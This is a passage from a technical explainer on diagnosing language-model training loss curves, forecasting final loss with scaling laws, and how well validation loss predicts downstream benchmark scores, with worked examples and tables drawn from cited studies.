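If both curves suddenly rise, the model has probably become worse, because the two losses are measured on different text. The updates may have been too large, the model may have trained on unusual batches, or the hardware or software may have caused a numerical error.

Developers can tell these causes apart by restarting from a checkpoint saved before the spike. If the spike returns with the same batches but not with different ones, the original batches contributed to it. If a lower learning rate prevents the spike with the same batches, the updates were too large for those batches. If the spike depends on the machine or software version when everything else is the same, the cause is probably a numerical error.

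A spike in training loss alone may come from one hard batch, such as one containing a file of random characters, in which case it disappears at the next step. If only the validation loss spikes, developers should first score the same checkpoint on a larger sample of held-out text.

A small rise in validation loss isn't always a reason to stop a run. The developers of Galactica, a scientific language model, stopped training it when validation loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth pass through the data. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar rises when their 8.7-billion-parameter models began a new pass, but the loss soon started falling again. They think Galactica would have improved with more training.

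### Jumps when the data mixture changes

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.8 nats per token on web pages and 1.2 on code. With 10% code in the batches, the training loss is 2.64. If the developers raise the share of code to 30%, the loss drops at once to 2.32, although the model is the same. The opposite change would raise the loss just as suddenly and make the model look damaged.

If the training loss jumps when the data mixture changes, scoring the last checkpoint before the change on both the old and new mixtures shows how much of the jump comes from the text. A faulty file in the new data could also cause a jump, so it helps to check the loss for each source separately. The held-out loss for each domain shows whether the model is getting worse at text that has become rarer in training.

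Changes in loss near the end of a run are harder to interpret. Bergsma and colleagues note that most developers now add benchmark training questions or selected maths, code or instruction data late in training. If the learning rate is falling at the same time, either change can lower the loss. Developers can separate the two effects by also finishing a copy of the model on the old mixture with the same learning-rate decay.

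### An implausibly low validation loss

Leakage is the first thing to suspect when validation loss is far below the training loss or the forecast. It usually affects some documents much more than others, so developers should look at the losses of individual documents. They should also score the model on text written after its training data was collected.

The validation text may also be easy to predict. In that case, an older model that could not have been trained on it will have an unusually low loss on it too.

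An error in the evaluation program usually affects every document. The program may count the padding added to short sequences, or give the model access to the token it should predict. A simple test is to run the program on random text. If each token is drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of V tokens, no model can have an expected loss below ln V, and a model trained on ordinary text will do much worse. With OLMo 2's vocabulary, an average loss clearly below 11.5 nats would therefore prove that the program is faulty.

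### Falling training loss with rising validation loss

When validation loss rises while training loss keeps falling, the cause is usually overfitting, in which the model learns details of the training text that don't help with new text. But the training mixture may also have moved away from the kind of text in the validation set. You can distinguish the two causes by measuring loss on new documents from the current mixture. That loss rises if the model is overfitting and falls if only the mixture has changed.

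Average loss can rise while many predictions improve. If the probability of a true token falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss rises by 4.6 nats, which can outweigh small improvements on many other tokens. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports such a case in a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss rose, but on multiple-choice questions the difference in loss between wrong and right answers kept growing. Overconfidence on some passages may explain this.

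### How many passes before validation loss rises

Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. Four passes over 44 billion tokens gave the largest model a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one pass over 178 billion. To describe the declining value of repetition, they converted repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

equivalent new tokens = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

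The value of repeated text can be estimated with a formula that uses the number of unique tokens and the number of passes after the first. By this estimate, four passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over a dataset 3.7 times as large, and 16 passes to one 10.6 times as large. The limit is 16.4 times, however many passes are made. Because the loss predicted by the formula never rises with more training, it was too low for models trained for 44 passes, whose validation loss rose midway through training.

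*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found that validation loss fell throughout training when the data was repeated 4 times, but with 128 repetitions it rose in runs that relied mostly on ordinary next-token prediction. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained a 134-million-parameter model on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its validation loss fell to 4.97 nats after about five passes, then rose to 7.80 by pass 32. The table shows the pass with the lowest validation loss in three studies from 2026. For the last column, Min changed how documents were packed and how the model's token representations were trained, while the other two studies replaced some input tokens with random ones.

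| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Best pass | Best pass with measures against overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* | 336 million | 7.4 million | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* | 134 million | 7.4 million | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | 16 | 28 |
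| Min | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 20 | 32 |
| Min | 474 million | 1 billion | 32 | 80 |
| Min | 153 million | 1 billion | 112 | 240 |

Across these rows, models with more unique text per parameter could train for more passes. However, when Yang, Miao and Bordelon varied the corpus from 10 to 100 million tokens at a fixed model size in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the pass with the lowest validation loss stayed between about 9 and 14. In their experiments too, larger models reached the minimum earlier.

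The training recipe also has a large effect. Tuning the batch size moved the best pass in Min's experiments from 8 to 20 for the largest model and from 40 to 112 for the smallest. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay for repeated data was 30 times the usual value. This much weight decay isn't a safe default, because *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that it raises the loss when there is enough text to train without repeating any.

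*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that repeated tokens lose value faster in larger models and in models with more text per parameter. It estimates that four passes over the training text are safe only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about the Chinchilla amount of text, and that larger models should make fewer passes. This is an extrapolation, since the models in the study had at most 600 million parameters.

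Real corpora usually repeat some documents much more than others. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied the number of repeats. Held-out loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. With few repeats, the text is still almost new, and with very many, there are so few distinct repeated documents that they probably take up little of the model's capacity.

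Papers also differ in which loss they report. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the lowest validation loss of a run, while Muennighoff and colleagues use the final one. For the 134-million-parameter model above, the lowest is 4.97 and the final is 7.80.

### Stalled curves and forecasts of the final loss

If both curves go flat, the learning rate may be so high that the weights keep jumping around, or so low that they barely move. The model may also be close to the best loss it can reach at its size. Developers can test whether the rate is too high by lowering it on a copy of the run. If it was, the loss should drop quickly. If the rate is already very low, they can raise it on a copy and then lower it again. Bergsma and colleagues found that curves flatten earlier in runs with more tokens per parameter, so a long flat stretch can also be normal.

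To estimate how much improvement is left, developers can use a formula fitted to smaller runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each used once. E is the estimated floor. The second term is the loss a larger model could remove, and the third is the loss more text could remove. Developers train many small models to the end of their learning-rate schedules, fit the five constants to the final losses, and insert the N and D of the planned run.

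The best-known constants come from the Chinchilla study, but they were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of its results from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the exponents too much. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658

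For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, N^0.3478 is about 1,350 and D^0.3658 about 10,563. The second term is then 482.01/1,350 = 0.357 and the third is 2,085.43/10,563 = 0.197. The table compares this run with three others.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from limited data | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.357 | 0.197 | 2.372 |
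| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.328 |
| 2 billion | 100 billion | 0.281 | 0.197 | 2.295 |
| 2.24 billion | 44.7 billion | 0.270 | 0.265 | 2.352 |

According to the formula, no amount of new text could lower the 1-billion-parameter model's loss below 1.817 + 0.357 = 2.174 nats. Doubling either the text or the parameters doubles the compute, but doubling the parameters lowers the loss more. The last run needs the same compute as the first but ends 0.02 nats lower because its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is close to the best one under the corrected formula.

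Forecasts become less certain as the planned run gets larger. The original unrounded constants give 2.355 nats for the first run, 0.017 below the corrected forecast. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, they give 1.770, which is 0.095 below the corrected 1.865. Two formulas can fit the same small runs well and still disagree about a large one. The fitting method can also change the constants. On the Chinchilla data, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) obtained different constants when it fitted the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the way of counting parameters hardly changed the constants.

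The constants also depend on the text and tokenizer. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.87 nats for C4. Qin and colleagues estimated 1.35 nats for the OLMo 3 corpus, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6. A team should therefore fit the formula to its own small runs and use the Chinchilla constants only for a rough estimate.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss from smaller models. It trained them with the same methods, using at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured their final loss on its own code, which was not in the training set. It then fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, b is negative and c is the loss floor. Compute is enough as the only variable if model size and data grow together according to a fixed rule. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's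 training began, without using partial results from that run, and reports that the forecast was highly accurate. The report gives a graph but no numerical error, so outsiders can't tell exactly how close the forecast was.

### Loss curves that coincide after rescaling

A formula for the final loss doesn't show whether a run is on course halfway through. For that, developers can compare its curve with those of smaller models. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, divided each run's progress by its full length and rescaled its loss:

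rescaled loss = (current loss − floor) / (final loss − floor)

Researchers trained models of about 10 to 80 million parameters on images and chess games, giving each size the best amount of training for it. After rescaling, the models' loss curves were nearly identical. When the learning rate fell to zero, the rescaled curves of different models differed less than curves from repeated runs of the same model usually do.

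The scaling formula explains much of this. Above the floor, the loss is the sum of a term for model size and a term for training tokens. When compute is divided optimally between the two, the ratio r of the data term to the model term at the end of training is the same for every model size. After a fraction x of the run, the model term is the same as at the end, and the data term is x^(−b) times its final value. The rescaled loss is therefore (r·x^(−b) + 1)/(r + 1), which does not depend on model size. This derivation assumes a constant learning rate, but the curves also coincide under other schedules if all models use the same one.

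Rescaled loss can help forecast a run's final loss. Suppose the floor is 1.8 nats and a small model has a loss of 3.1 halfway through training and 2.8 at the end. Its rescaled loss halfway is (3.1 − 1.8)/(2.8 − 1.8) = 1.3. If a larger model has the same rescaled loss halfway, and its actual loss at that point is 2.45, it should finish at 1.8 + (2.45 − 1.8)/1.3 = 2.30.

Bergsma and colleagues extended the result to language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves coincided when the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and learning rates and weight decay that matched the length of the run. Meta's Llama 2 models didn't meet these conditions, and their curves didn't coincide.

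Comparing the training loss curves of a 1.8-billion-parameter model and a 500-million-parameter model revealed a fault in the larger model's training. The curves began to diverge at around 60% of the run, when the larger model's job restarted on a different allocation of computers, but its smoothed training loss rose visibly only after 90%. The developers traced the problem to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss, which occurred only with certain batch sizes. After they fixed the code and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the new curve closely followed the smaller model's.

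Some departures from the expected curve, however, are not faults in training. In the runs with the most tokens per parameter, the larger models' training loss fell below the expected curve near the end, while their held-out loss followed its expected curve. The training curve alone would not have shown that the extra improvement was specific to the training data.

*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) reported that validation curves also coincide when the batch size changes during training, whether progress is measured in training steps or in tokens. *Abra* (2026) found the same for models that generate images. Bu and colleagues combined the shared curve with a forecast of the final loss. Using models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, they forecast the validation curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% along its whole length.

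At a loss of 2.3 nats, 0.5% is about 0.012 nats, so the method can detect a serious fault but not a very small difference between two designs. The 7-billion-parameter run also took only about three times the compute of the largest run used for the forecast. For a much larger model, or one with a new optimizer or data mixture, developers would have to show again that the curves coincide.

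## How task performance follows from loss

Validation loss averages prediction errors over a whole corpus, but most tests count correct answers. Whether a lower loss raises the test score depends on how well the model predicts the tokens in the test's answers and how the test converts the model's probabilities into points.

### From corpus loss to a correct answer

A model with a loss of 2.5 nats on web text might have a loss of 0.3 on the answers to simple sums and 4 on the names of rare minerals. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) explains why loss on a corpus differs from loss on a task's answers. Some documents in a corpus are much easier to predict than others, so the average loss may be a poor guide to the loss on the few that resemble the task. If the corpus contains nothing like the question, the loss on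 its answer also depends on how well the model generalises, which can vary with model size and other factors.

If the losses on an answer's tokens add up to S nats, a model that samples each token from its predicted probabilities produces exactly that answer with probability e^(−S). The table compares a one-token answer with a ten-token answer at the same average loss per token.

| Loss per token (nats) | Chance of a correct one-token answer | Chance of a correct ten-token answer |
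|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

A smooth fall in loss can look like the sudden appearance of an ability. On a test with 200 ten-token answers, halving the loss from 1.0 to 0.5 raises the expected number of correct answers from 0.01 to 1.3, too small a change to notice. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the number from 74 to 121. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula for this effect and credits it to earlier work.

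Real tests differ from this calculation in several ways. For example, loss varies between questions. If two questions have summed losses of 1 and 9 nats, the model answers the first correctly 37% of the time and the second almost never, for an average of 18%. If both had a summed loss of 5 nats, the mean loss would be the same, but the average accuracy would be 0.7%. Many evaluation programs also pick the most probable token at every step instead of sampling one. With a loss of exactly 0.5 nats on each token, every correct token has a probability of 0.61, so such a program would always produce the right answer.

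Success rates also depend on the number of attempts allowed. If a model has a 0.7% chance of solving a programming problem on each attempt, it has about a 50% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the negative logarithm of the success rate on such problems falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, and falls faster for models with more training.

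Forecasters can undo much of the exponential effect by taking logarithms, since the logarithm of e^(−S) is −S. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, by extrapolating the average logarithm of the pass rate from much smaller models. The average improved smoothly, but performance on individual problems sometimes got worse as the models grew.

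### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict

In many multiple-choice tests, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each listed option and counts the question as correct if the right option has the highest one, so the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Right option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Right option's share | Result |
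|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 50% | correct |
| Larger model | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 40% | wrong |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability, so its loss on that answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of option A rose even more. This can easily happen when a model learns what kind of answer fits a question before it learns which answer is true.

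Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this weakens the link between training and scores. For each question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between training compute and results across models from five open families. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all listed options, the figure fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and the other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

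Scoring with partial credit doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared errors of all the option probabilities, so it also changes when probability moves between wrong options. These changes don't cancel out over many questions, because the result on each question depends on whether a particular wrong option becomes more probable than the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together with more compute, but that for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

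### Bits per byte of correct answers

Developers of small models often can't use accuracy, because the models score close to zero or chance. They can instead measure the bits per byte of the reference answer alone, with the question as context. If the ten-token answer from the first table has 40 bytes, this measure falls from 0.36 to 0.18 as the loss per token falls from 1.0 to 0.5 nats. It shows steady progress where the number of correct answers barely changes. Qin and colleagues use it for GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and HumanEval.

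The measure leaves out the wrong options, so it isn't enough to predict whether a multiple-choice score will rise. It also depends on one wording of the answer. A model can lower its loss on worked maths solutions by learning how people write them, without getting more problems right, and the measure doesn't count a correct solution that uses another method. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which measure of this kind to use for code and other free-form answers.

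### Loss thresholds

Du and colleagues tested how far corpus loss alone determines task scores. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and scored the checkpoints on twelve tasks. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same corpus, tokenizer and basic architecture, and the loss they measured was the training loss.

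On each task, models with the same loss had about the same score, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight tasks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores rose steadily as the loss fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99.

On the other four (GSM8K, its Chinese translation, and the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. The correlations were weaker, between −0.83 and −0.90, because a straight line is a poor fit for a curve with a flat part.

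The exam questions have four options, so long answers can't explain the flat part. Du and colleagues also checked whether the all-or-nothing scoring was responsible, but the average probability of the right option stayed flat too. Before the threshold, the Brier score improved but was never better than 0.75, the value for giving each option a probability of 0.25. The question format doesn't seem to be the cause either, since a reading test with a similar format had no threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tasks are harder.

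A threshold in loss explains why some abilities once seemed to belong only to large models. As an illustration, if the threshold of 2.2 nats applied to losses forecast with the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 100 billion tokens would need about 6.6 billion parameters to reach it, while one trained on 1 trillion tokens would need only 1.7 billion. Researchers who compared only models trained on 100 billion tokens would conclude that the ability requires a large model.

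The value of 2.2 applies only to that corpus and tokenizer. The finding also implies that task performance is hard to forecast, because results from models whose loss is still above a threshold don't show where the threshold is, or whether there is one.

### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

Gadre and colleagues tried to forecast scores that they hadn't yet measured. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web-based corpora and related the loss on C4's validation text to the error rate on tasks:

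error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the average result over 17 tasks. With ε = 1, k = 1 and γ = 10, the formula gives the chance of getting a ten-token answer wrong. The researchers then forecast the results of models with 6.9 billion parameters from runs that together took a twentieth of the compute. The table gives the difference between the forecast and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate.

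| Training corpus | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

If the true error rate on a task is 30%, a forecast that is 80% off misses it by 24 percentage points, so forecasts for single tasks were sometimes useless even when the forecast for the average was excellent. The average is easier to forecast because forecasts that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, and tasks that improve at different losses combine into a smoother curve.

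The 0.05% error for RedPajama is probably partly luck. It rose to 10.64% when the researchers left the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the fit. They had also kept only tasks on which at least one small model beat chance by 10 points, which excludes tasks like MMLU, where only larger models reach that threshold.

### Comparing models from different developers

The models in these experiments shared a tokenizer and much of their design. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public base models from many developers, with different tokenizers, architectures and training data. They measured bits per character on recent text, to limit the chance that the models had trained on it, and gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens. They matched the text to the ability being tested: web pages for knowledge and common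 sense, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for maths.

Across twelve benchmarks, the average score had a correlation of −0.93 with the average bits per character, and scores typically deviated from a straight line by 3.1 percentage points. This fit is close enough to separate weak models from strong ones, but two models whose predicted scores are 2 points apart could easily have actual scores in the opposite order.

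The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the task, as when Huang and colleagues compared maths scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. For MMLU, the correlation strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they replaced web pages with textbooks. They excluded the three Qwen models from the maths results because these had apparently trained on benchmark questions. The three models scored higher than their loss predicted, as one would expect, because training on test questions raises scores much more than it lowers loss on mathematics papers.

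*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), a later study of code models, found a curve instead of a straight line. In newer models, bits per character no longer had a clear relation to scores on the three Python tests that Huang and colleagues had used. The study added tests in other programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code. The logarithm of the combined score then had a correlation of −0.956 with bits per character. On such a curve, each further reduction of, say, 0.05 bits multiplies the score by the same factor, as in the ten-token example. Over a narrow range the curve looks straight, which may be why the earlier study found a line.

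To get usable scores, the researchers first had to train every model briefly on about 5,000 examples of the expected answer format. StarCoder2-3B left 136 answers on one benchmark empty before this training and one after it. The empty answers had lowered its score but were not evidence of how well it could program.

### Repeated and paraphrased text

Developers who run short of text train on the same documents several times or have another model paraphrase them. These methods might lower validation loss without improving task scores to the same degree. Qin and colleagues tested this in 2026 with models of 14 to 600 million parameters, trained on new, repeated or paraphrased text. They plotted the models' results against bits per byte on held-out documents from the same corpus.

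Plotted against validation loss, the average bits per byte of correct answers fell on a single curve for runs of all sizes and methods. So did the average accuracy on five tests that small models can partly solve, such as LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Each individual task also gave a single curve. A model that reached a certain loss by repeating its text was as good at these tasks as one that reached it with new text.

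Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts downstream ability independently of the training setting. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because every model had the same architecture and tokenizer, and even the paraphrases came from documents in the same corpus. They judged the agreement from graphs and give no number for how far the runs lie from the curve. Results at 600 million parameters also can't show whether the curve continues smoothly for harder tasks.

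### When the prediction holds

Such agreement may be the exception. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores relate to pretraining loss. Only 39% of cases closely followed a straight line after the usual transformations, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

Loss is still related to ability in some of the other 61% of cases. A task whose score changes sharply at a threshold fails a test for straight lines even if loss determines the score exactly. But a developer with only small models doesn't know in advance which shape the curve will have, so it still can't forecast these scores reliably. The causes of such failures are often hard to trace. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling trends and found that most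 leave out details needed to reproduce their fits.

In the experiments with close fits, each fit covered models trained on the same corpus. Du and colleagues and Qin and colleagues each used one corpus and one recipe, and Gadre and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each training corpus. A developer can therefore expect a lower loss to bring a higher score when the models have similar training data and recipes, and when the score is an average over many tasks that the models can already partly solve. The held-out text should also resemble the tasks.

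Changing the training data most easily breaks the relation between loss and task performance. Krajewski and colleagues trained one series of models on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% maths, and another on C4 alone. The C4 models improved normally on general questions but stayed at chance on code and maths, a failure that would not show in their loss on C4's validation text. Even when trained on identical data, models with equal loss can differ in ability if their designs or training methods differ. All these results are for base models, and post-training can change their scores considerably.

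### Predicting scores directly from the training budget

Developers can forecast a task score by predicting the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, so an error in the predicted loss also affects the predicted score. In the ten-token example, a developer who expects a loss of 0.12 nats per token instead of 0.10 will forecast a score of 30% instead of 37%.

Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, left out the loss and predicted scores from training compute. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they used the formula

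−ln Q = A / C^α

where C is the compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. On a test with four options, for example, an accuracy of 70% gives Q = (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. Suppose α is 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves −ln Q. A model series that starts at Q = 6% then rises to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with each tenfold increase. The formula thus produces the slow start, fast middle and slow finish that many benchmarks show.

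The study included 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The researchers fitted the formula to the smaller runs and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct forecasts missed by an average of 2.0% of the actual score, while two methods that used loss on the tasks as an intermediate step missed by 6.4% and 6.7%. The same paper also reports an average error of 4.7% for the direct formula over twelve benchmarks, so the size of the formula's advantage is uncertain. The error again varied widely between benchmarks, from 0.6% for a set of science questions to 13.4% for a programming test.

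Despite these results, loss can still be a good indicator of ability. When Krajewski and colleagues compared several kinds of loss with accuracy on models they had already trained, an S-shaped curve explained over 95% of the variation. The direct formula is useful for planning a larger run with the same recipe. A developer can't use it to check whether a change to the data or the optimizer improved the model, because the compute stays the same while the loss can change.

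The direct formula can't predict when an ability first appears either, because the researchers fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance. They left out weaker results because those were too noisy.

### How small a difference in loss still matters

Developers often compare corpora or training methods on small models and use the winner for a large one. DataDecide (2025) tested this with 25 corpora. For about 80% of the pairs of corpora, the one that gave better task scores at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The other 20% are probably mostly pairs of similar quality, which are the pairs a developer is most likely to need help with.

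Small models' task scores can rarely confirm a small improvement in loss. Chen and colleagues tested eight versions of a 150-million-parameter model on five benchmarks. The versions differed in how the researchers had altered the training text to delay overfitting. They replaced some tokens with random ones, reversed half of the sequences, or sometimes had the model predict a token further ahead than the next one.

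| Training method | Validation loss (nats) | Mean accuracy | Mean accuracy without COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random tokens, reversal and later tokens | 3.792 | 42.9% | 39.1% |
| Reversal and later tokens | 3.824 | 42.1% | 38.9% |
| 15% random tokens | 3.826 | 42.5% | 39.7% |
| Later tokens | 3.870 | 43.3% | 39.2% |
| 15% random tokens and reversal | 3.884 | 41.2% | 39.1% |
| 15% random tokens and later tokens | 3.909 | 41.2% | 38.4% |
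| Reversal | 3.910 | 42.5% | 39.1% |
| Unaltered text | 4.000 | 41.0% | 38.7% |

The model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy, and the most accurate model had the fourth-lowest loss. The rank correlation between lower loss and higher accuracy is about 0.6. Chen and colleagues estimate that a difference of 0.05 nats corresponds to only 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy at this size. They still consider the loss a sound target because all seven altered versions beat the unaltered one on average.

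That support depends heavily on one test. COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, has only 100 questions in this evaluation, and the models scored between 50% and 60% on it. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, which amounts to 1 point in the average of five tests. When COPA is left out, as in the last column of the table, the range of average scores shrinks from 2.3 points to about 1.2, a different model comes first, and one of the altered versions falls below the unaltered one. HellaSwag adds almost nothing to the comparison because all eight models scored between 25.1% and 26.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

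A developer would need about 20,000 questions to detect a true difference of 1 point at around 43% accuracy, with a margin of two standard errors, if each model answered a different set. Using the same questions for both models reduces the number, but it remains far above 100. A loss difference of 0.05 nats is more than three times the chance variation between samples of a million C4 tokens. A developer can therefore rank two small models by loss long before their task scores can separate them. To find out whether the gain is useful, the developer has to test larger models or use many more questions.

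## Why models with the same loss can differ in ability

Lower loss usually goes with higher task scores, but two base models with the same validation loss can still differ in ability. They may predict different tokens well, or one may have an architecture that handles long documents poorly. Their weights may respond differently to later training, or they may have been trained on different text. These differences can all arise in pretraining, before a company turns similar base models into very different reasoning models.

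### Rare tokens in the average

The average loss weights each string by how often it occurs. Suppose "the" makes up 4% of the tokens and a drug's name makes up one in a million. Lowering the loss on "the" by 0.01 nats then lowers the average 50 times as much as lowering the loss on the drug's name from 8 nats to zero. Magnusson and colleagues found in their Paloma experiments that a few frequent strings account for most of the loss.

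The tokens that make an answer right or wrong are often rare, such as a name or a number. Suppose 1 token in 100 is like this, and a model's loss on these tokens falls from 4 nats to 1. The probability of a typical one rises from 2% to 37%, but the average loss falls by only 0.03 nats. Another model could get the same reduction by improving 0.03 nats on every token, which would raise a probability of 50% to only 51.5%.

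Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether losses on individual tokens help to forecast task scores. They trained a small neural network on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 corpora. For a new run, the network takes the task scores from the first fifth of training and the model's probabilities for 256,000 validation tokens, and predicts the scores on 66 tasks for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to the average loss, even though the curve had the advantage of using the run's actual future loss.

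A version of the network that used only earlier task scores, which the curve ignores, achieved about 90% of this gain. The token probabilities added the remaining amount, roughly 0.16 percentage points. The table gives the average errors on four tasks, in percentage points.

| Task | Curve from average loss | Network with earlier scores only | With average probability added | With token probabilities added |
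|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.01 | 0.92 | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| PIQA | 2.61 | 1.38 | 2.27 | 0.74 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.96 | 2.18 | 3.62 | 1.91 |
| MMLU | 3.57 | 2.11 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

Adding the average made the forecast worse on three of these four tasks, while adding the token probabilities improved it on all four. The network received the average probability, which hardly changes when a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, so the comparison isn't quite a test of average loss. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks scored by accuracy, so the benefit could differ for answers that a model writes itself.

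Developers can save the loss on each token before averaging, which takes almost no extra work. They can then report separate losses for numbers, names or any other group of tokens that matters for their tasks.

### Architecture and long documents

A model can predict most tokens from the text just before them, so a design that makes distant text harder to use may barely raise the average loss. Developers also usually pretrain with fairly short context windows and lengthen them near the end, so for most of the run the loss doesn't measure how well the model handles very long documents.

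Models can differ widely in ability in ways that the loss doesn't reflect. Bertsch and colleagues trained 26 models of about the same size on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer. After 140 billion tokens of pretraining, they trained each model on another 10 billion tokens with a 64,000-token window, then scored it on HELMET, a collection of tasks with long inputs. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

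| Measurement | Share of the variation in HELMET scores explained |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 29% |
| Loss at the end of the long-context training | 6% |
| Bits per byte of correct answers on 16 ordinary benchmarks | 17% |
| HELMET with 8,000-token inputs, before the long-context training | 32% |
| Number of unfavourable design choices | 67% |

The last row counts four choices, each of which at least one of the Olmo, Llama and Qwen model families has made. Three of them change attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much to use each earlier token:

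- Query-key normalisation rescales the vectors that determine these weights, which makes training more stable.
- Grouped-query attention has several parts of a layer share the same stored information about earlier tokens, which saves memory.
- Sliding-window attention restricts three of every four layers to the latest 4,096 tokens.

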